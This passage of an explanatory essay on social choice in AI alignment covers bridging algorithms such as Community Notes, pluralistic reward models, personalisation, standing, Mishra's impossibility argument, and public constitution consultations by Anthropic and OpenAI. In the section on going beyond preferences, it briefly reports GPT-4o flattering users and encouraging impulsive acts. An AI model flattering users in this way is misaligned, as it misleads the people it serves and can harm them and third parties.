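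The algorithm is a form of collaborative filtering. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives its prediction of how user u will rate note n:

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is how generous the rater is. The viewpoint factors f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a common scale, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's score is i(n), its helpfulness beyond what generosity and shared viewpoint explain. X's basic rule shows notes that score at least 0.40. Notes at or below −0.08 count as unhelpful, and those in between are labeled "needs more ratings" and stay hidden. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the system infers viewpoints by finding what best accounts for the differences in how people rate notes. It isn't told who is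 liberal or conservative.

Suppose that raters sit at −1 (left) or +1 (right), that they are equally generous, and that μ is 0.2.

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 77 of 100 | 0.27 |
| Note 2 | 18 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 35 of 50 | 0.42 |

Note 1 has more supporters and a higher approval rate, but X shows only note 2. The calculation in effect averages the two sides' approval rates, regardless of how many people on each side rated the note, and subtracts μ. That gives 0.30 for note 1 and 0.50 for note 2. A penalty on large scores then lowers both. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), this penalty works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness.

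The penalty prevents many notes with few ratings from appearing. In the example, a note that 70% of each side finds helpful needs 36 ratings before it appears, so a good note on an obscure post may never appear. *Needs More Ratings* examines notes that pass every other core test and fail only on this score. It also points out that one more "helpful" rating from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can lower the score, because the model may then attribute more of the note's support to viewpoint.

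Notes that one side dislikes also stay hidden, even if they are accurate. The algorithm measures agreement across viewpoints, which is only indirect evidence of truth. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) observes that the algorithm determines which contributors shape public discussion as well as which information appears.

Bridging protects two large camps from each other, but it does much less for small minorities. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes how X limits the viewpoint factor to one dimension to avoid overfitting, though X expects to add dimensions as the data grow. A religious minority might make up 10% of both the left and the right. If all its members find a note insulting and everyone else finds it helpful, 90% of each side approves and the note scores close to 0.7. A note that explains why a joke offends this minority might win over all its members but only 40% of everyone else. In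 that case, 46% of each side approves, and the note scores about 0.26 at most and stays hidden. X's deployed system adds topic-based and group-based models and further tests, which may help in some of these cases, but each model still represents viewpoint with a single factor.

*Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm, states in its subtitle that crowd wisdom and bridging algorithms "can inform understanding and reduce the spread of misinformation", but readers can benefit only from notes that are published. For whole feeds, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge included a form of bridging among its alternatives, and the average benefit across those alternatives was small. A platform could also combine bridging with the Bluesky feed's limit on prolific posters.

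### Several reward models in place of one

If people want different things, a developer can keep several reward models and train a separate language model for each. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a way to do this without sorting raters into groups, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They look for a small set of reward functions, each with a weight, such that for every pair of answers

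total weight of the functions that prefer y to y′ = share of raters who prefer y to y′

A weighted set of reward functions is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the functions that rank one answer higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. A single reward function can only predict that everyone prefers the same answer, so its squared error on a pair that splits 60–40 is at least 0.4², or 0.16. In the profile over A, B and C, two functions remove the error. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4.

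Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt. But an approximately calibrated set can be small, because the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The developer builds the set by training one reward model at a time on the remaining errors and adjusting the weights. In the paper's experiments, these sets had a lower error than the best possible single function.

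The developer can then show users several answers, merge the answers into one statement, or let users pick the model that suits them. The developer can also choose a model at random for each request according to the weights, which adds variety but has the same drawback as other proportional rules.

The method works without data on who made each comparison, but it requires several raters per pair, which most datasets lack. A calibrated set may also include rankings that no rater holds. In the tied example above, half the raters rank the answers B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but two functions that rank them A, B, C and C, B, A also fit the data perfectly. Neither function ranks B first, so a user who likes B best would have no model that matches their preference.

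The paper also proves that a developer can remove extreme functions without losing much calibration. This is meant to exclude views that most people would strongly reject, but it can also exclude a minority's views. Suppose 5% of raters disagree with the other 95% about every pair. Dropping the function that represents them removes their views from the set but adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared error.

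### Chatbots and feeds for one person

Personal reward models go further and give each user a reward function of their own. Few users provide enough comparisons to train one from scratch. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers therefore place all users in a shared space with few dimensions. One version combines a few common reward functions in different proportions:

r(u, x, y) = Σ w_k(u) · r_k(x, y)

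A few comparisons are then enough to estimate the weights w_k(u) for user u. This is collaborative filtering again, and it can lose rare tastes in the same way.

Platforms can instead ask users directly what they value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model labels each post with the values it expresses, such as achievement or caring, from a list of 19 that psychologists have studied across cultures. Each user gives every value a positive or negative weight, through a questionnaire or a set of controls, and the system ranks posts by the weighted total. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could distinguish the resulting feed from their usual one. They did so less reliably as they adjusted more values at once, though the decline levelled off. The controls therefore have a recognisable effect, but the experiments do not show that people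 are better off with the new feed.

A fixed list of values can leave out what a minority cares about. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offer 78 values in a browser extension that re-ranks a user's X feed in real time. In studies with 12 and 257 participants, they found that people's varied needs required a large library of values. However, fewer people may be willing to read a longer menu.

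### Does personalisation end the collective problem?

Personalisation removes many conflicts, because people who want different answers no longer have to share one. But several collective decisions remain.

Someone has to choose the default settings, and many people never change them. Others cannot ask for what they need. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't tell a chatbot to mention it, and comparisons between college essays won't reveal that the student needs it. If a developer sets the default by majority preference, the original problem returns for the people least able to correct it.

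Newcomers have no history, so the system has to treat them as typical. Members of the majority therefore get suitable answers from the start, while minorities are served less well. Suppose the members of a group pick a certain kind of answer 80% of the time and everyone else picks it 20% of the time. Each such choice then multiplies the odds that a user belongs to the group by four. If the group makes up 10% of users, a newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 9. The probability that they belong to the group is 31% after one such choice and 64% after two. If the group makes up only 1% of users, it takes four such choices for the probability to exceed 50%.

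Personalisation also doesn't remove externalities, such as the harm to a colleague when the model flatters a user who is quarrelling with them. It can make these harms worse, because the model learns which users reward flattery.

Personalisation must therefore have limits that apply to everyone. A developer might let users choose a religious or secular tone but not a chatbot that helps them harass someone. Halpern and colleagues' survey also reports calls to limit personalisation for the user's own sake, because it may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. That reason is more contestable, since many users would call such a limit paternalistic. Either way, setting the limits requires a rule that covers people who disagree about them.

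The table compares the rules, including what a developer must know to apply them.

| Rule | Whom it favours | Information needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | The group with the lowest reward | Several comparisons from each rater, and the number of groups | The result depends on what counts as zero for each group |
| Proportional answers | Supporters of each answer, according to their number | The vote on every pair of answers | Ignores how much people care, and often gives users someone else's favourite |
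| Harm-bounded welfare | People who would otherwise lose | Each person's preferences, including their strength | Protecting a few people can cost everyone else a lot |
| Public-spirited welfare | The group as a whole, within limits on personal loss | The same, plus a degree of public spirit | Some people still lose |
| Random dictatorship | Everyone equally, whatever they have at stake | Each person's choice on each prompt | Can lose almost all the achievable welfare |
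| Bridging | People on both sides of the main divide | Many ratings per item, linked to raters | Overlooks minorities that the main divide does not separate |
| Calibrated reward models | Each viewpoint, according to its support | Several raters per pair, but not their identities | May represent viewpoints that nobody holds |
| Personal reward models | Users with a long history and common tastes | Comparisons from each user | Serves newcomers and rare tastes poorly, and ignores third parties |
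| User-chosen values | Users who set the controls | Stated values, and labels for every post | Leaves everyone else with the default, and ignores third parties |

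## Who should decide whose preferences count?

Each of these rules starts from a list of people whose preferences count, and no rule can draw up that list. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's views must first settle three matters:

- Standing. Whose views does the system include?
- Measurement. How does it find out what each of these people thinks?
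- Aggregation. How does it combine their views into one?

Baum is responding to the hope that developers can avoid imposing their own values by having a system learn society's values. Developers cannot leave the three choices to the system, because those choices determine what it will learn. Elections have the same problem. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

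Suppose a developer holds a vote on whether teenagers should have a say in how a chatbot talks to them, and 45% of adults and 90% of teenagers are in favour. The proposal fails if only adults vote, but passes with 56% if teenagers cast a quarter of the votes. Each electorate votes to keep its own membership, so the developer cannot use the result to decide which electorate is right.

How preferences are measured can matter as much as whose preferences count. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The results ranged from valuing future gains slightly more than present ones to giving them no value at all, and much of the spread seems to come from differences in the studies' methods. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copies her driving will go fast, while one that follows her stated views on how cars should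 drive will save energy. Designers of recommender systems face the same choice when they decide whether to infer preferences from clicks or survey answers.

Aggregating preferences is hardest when people hold values they refuse to trade off. One person may think nobody should ever pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. A system cannot weigh these views against each other if it treats both as infinitely strong, but if it caps their strength, it misrepresents what both people believe.

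Baum concludes that the case for following society's views is weak, since developers who do so face much the same ethical decisions as developers who choose an ethical theory. This goes a little too far, because he grants that consulting people can reduce how much designers impose their own views, and the history of women's suffrage shows that a badly chosen electorate can correct itself. But he is right that a developer who claims only to follow the public has made three decisions that need defending.

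### Children, non-users, future people and foreigners

About a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Baum thinks that excluding children may do little harm if their parents have standing, because parents care about their children's interests. That seems right for many questions, but it is less convincing when a teenager asks a chatbot about something they are hiding from their parents, or when generations disagree, as they do about gay rights.

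Non-users are easier to include. Baum cites a finding that the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% per mile depending on how they were programmed. If the cars learn only from their occupants, they will tend to drive faster, and other people will breathe the extra pollution. Too many people are affected to ask each one, but a random sample of the whole population will include non-users, which a sample of users cannot do at any size.

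Nobody can survey future people, so someone alive has to speak for them. Baum points out that they could vastly outnumber the present population. If each future person had one vote, their representatives would outvote everyone alive, and if they had none, their interests would depend on the goodwill of living people, who tend to value the future less. How many votes to give these representatives is therefore an ethical choice that no poll can settle. Decisions about pollution or natural resources affect future people, but most chatbot answers hardly do.

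*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an online essay in the *California Law Review*, objects that a team in San Francisco determined the values of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which operates in dozens of countries. A worldwide vote on those values would need a rule for weighting countries. One vote per person would give India and China together about a third of the total, while one vote per country would give Iceland as much say as India. Countries are also crude units, since Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within all five countries they surveyed.

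### Mishra's impossibility argument

Even if everyone agreed on who has standing, Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that no RLHF model could be aligned democratically with all of them. The first half of the argument rests on Arrow's theorem:

1. Several raters rank a model's possible outputs, and the developer combines their rankings by some rule.
2. A democratic rule must respect unanimous preferences, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, return a consistent ranking and have no dictator.
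3. Arrow proved that no rule does all this when there are three or more options.
4. There is therefore no unique voting rule for aligning a model democratically.

The second half rests on Sen's theorem about personal control:

1. Every user has some private preferences that should be nobody else's business, such as which stereotypes a chatbot avoids when talking to them.
2. A democratic rule must respect unanimous preferences, whatever people's preferences are.
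3. Sen proved that no such rule can also protect the private choices of even two people.
4. A democratically trained model will therefore violate somebody's private preferences, so developers should build models that are "narrowly aligned" to particular groups.

The second premise is the weak point in the first half of the argument, because a developer can give up one of Arrow's requirements and still have a rule that many people would call democratic.

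| What the developer gives up | What becomes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Working for every possible set of preferences | Majority vote, where opinions line up along one axis | No guarantee where they do not |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The Borda count, which RLHF approximates | Near-copies of an answer can change the result |
| A ranking as the outcome | Maximal lotteries | Chance decides some answers |
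| Using rankings alone | Maximising average utility | Someone must compare how strongly different people feel |

RLHF already violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so Arrow's theorem describes a tradeoff developers are making and does not stop them from combining preferences. Few people would give up the ban on dictators, but Mishra notes that this condition is too weak, because a rule that gave all the power to two raters would satisfy it.

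Mishra is right that reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, as the earlier profile of 23 ballots showed, but his illustration of Sen's theorem does not work. In it, a chatbot can call a political party fascist, say it is not fascist, or stay neutral. One rater prefers neutrality, then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other prefers "not fascist", then neutrality, then "fascist". Mishra lets the second rater decide between "not fascist" and neutrality and finds a contradiction, but the chatbot can say "not fascist" without one. The second rater wants that answer, and it does not violate the only preference the two raters share, which is for neutrality over "fascist".

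The theorem is sound, as the earlier case of Ann and Ben showed, but it does not support Mishra's remedy. The theorem applies to any two people, so a model built for a small group can face the same conflict as a model built for everyone. On many matters, one chatbot with personal settings can avoid the conflict without a separate model for each group, by ignoring people's wishes about each other's answers.

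Whether universal alignment is impossible depends on what the term means. Two people with opposite tastes are enough, without any theorem, to rule out a single answer that everybody likes best. But neither theorem rules out a procedure that people who disagree could accept as fair. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, use the term in the second sense, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel.

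Mishra's other recommendation is more convincing. He proposes that the document describing each model list the voting rule used to combine ratings. Two companies could hire raters with identical preferences and still produce different models because they combine the ratings differently. Auditors could not tell why the models differed unless the companies published their rules.

### Is training a vote at all?

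A paid rater who applies a developer's guidelines is more like an exam marker than a voter. OpenAI wrote the instructions for the InstructGPT raters and screened the raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. If raters are like exam markers, disagreement among them is mostly error, and voting theory is barely relevant to it.

This is a fair description of much paid rating, but guidelines don't cover every case. Even the screened raters often disagreed, and the training procedure had to settle those disagreements. Ordinary users who click thumbs-up follow no guidelines. Where guidelines do determine the ratings, the people who wrote them, rather than the raters, have standing in Baum's sense.

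A second objection is that developers now rely heavily on written principles, and that in constitutional AI a model's judgements replace many of the human comparisons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's current document, says it plays a crucial role in training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers written principles an advantage over RLHF because the public can read and debate a list of principles but not thousands of choices by crowdworkers.

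That advantage is real, but preferences still have to be aggregated, partly when the constitution is written. *Claude's Constitution* credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* sums up its answer to the question of who decides as "Anthropic decides". Including Claude models also touches on one of Baum's harder questions, whether AI systems should themselves have standing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise observe that alignment methods tend to combine different people's values, often implicitly.

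The rest of the decision depends on how the principles are interpreted. Suppose 95% of people want a chatbot to be honest and 95% want it to be kind. A user asks whether their late father's novel is any good, and it is not. The two votes don't show what people would want here, so the judging model decides. OpenAI ran into this problem when it had a model rank answers by the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. OpenAI says the instruction to fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" could lead to quite different rankings. It adds that the judging model had already been trained on human preference data. Earlier raters may therefore still influence how an AI judge interprets the principles.

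A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to combine. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences fail to capture the content of people's values, some of which may not be comparable on one scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. This idea is appealing in the case of the flattering GPT-4o, because many users seemed to like its answers, but few people would say a good adviser should encourage impulsive acts, as GPT-4o did.

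Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on these standards. This does not avoid social choice, because someone must still decide who is relevant, which is the question of standing, and what happens if the stakeholders cannot agree. Requiring unanimity gives everyone a veto, and anything less is a voting rule. But people would be answering "what should an assistant do?" instead of "which answer do you like?", and that may well be a better question.

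### A constitution by public vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the American public a version of that question in 2023. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals they considered out of scope.

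Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose two thirds of participants are in group 1. A statement with 99% support in group 1 and 70% in group 2 has 89% support overall, but it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but it was stricter than that, because a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed. Like other bridging methods, it does not protect a minority spread across both groups. The number of groups also matters, since a statement with 86% support in each of three groups would score only 0.64.

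The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's list contained 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between answers, which produced a constitution of 75 principles. About half of its concepts overlapped with Anthropic's, but it put more stress on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

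Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. People who compared the two found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model was more likely to explain why the moon landing was real, but it more often declined to give political opinions. As a result, its answers resembled the opinions of every American political group slightly less, by two to three percentage points, so the public evidently did not want a chatbot to copy its own opinions.

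This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model followed the public's wishes, because the researchers did not measure that directly. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow specific principles. Participants voted on each principle separately, and the model had to handle conflicts between them. The public had considerable power over the text, subject to the researchers' editing, but the result was an experimental model, not a product.

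### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI consulted about as many people, from more countries, but gave them less control. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people who could read English reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each. They lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choice, but did not review the Model Spec itself.

OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of the judging model described above, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

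According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, one change OpenAI adopted clarified that political content for a broad audience is allowed regardless of the topic or politician. OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. It rejected political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass targeting, and it postponed erotica for adults until it had better safeguards.

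There are good reasons for some of these decisions. Participants judged single answers, so they had no reason to consider the effects of sending tailored propaganda to millions of people. Individual ratings miss externalities of this kind. But OpenAI also chose the prompts, inferred the proposals and never checked the final wording with participants. It reported that changes were less likely to go through for higher-ranking rules in the Model Spec. The public therefore acted as an adviser and had the most influence over the least fundamental rules. OpenAI did not report whether the changes altered its models' behaviour.

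### What developers and others have tried since

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI published *CoVal*, which contains more data from the same participants. They had asked participants to rate possible criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and to add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time.

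A readable list of criteria can hide how much aggregation went into it. In the full version, the scoring formula weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views. They offer the dataset for studying disagreement and diagnosing models, but it gives participants no power over any model. They also state that the criteria do not represent OpenAI's views.

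Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. The survey included only users, and learning what people hope for is different from letting them choose a chatbot's rules.

Assemblies outside the companies can give people more time to think, but they have less access to model training. In November 2025, a citizens' assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals about AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them alongside a survey of 734 residents. In a deliberative forum on AI agents that Stanford FSI describes, participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but became open to them if there were safeguards, a condition they could not have expressed with a single click.

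None of these exercises gave the public a binding say over a model in general use. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless presents the company's consultations as a way to "help keep humanity in control". That phrase describes an ambition more than the current process, in which the company can decline any proposal.

Some proposals from 2026 would go further. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council, which companies would join voluntarily but with support from federal purchasing rules. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of both AI companies and governments, to decide how fast the technology should advance. Giving such bodies binding power would be difficult in the United States. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier,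 2026) argues that regulating the content of AI constitutions runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Purchasing rules avoid some of that difficulty, but they give leverage to whichever government is buying, and most of a chatbot's users may have no vote in choosing that government.
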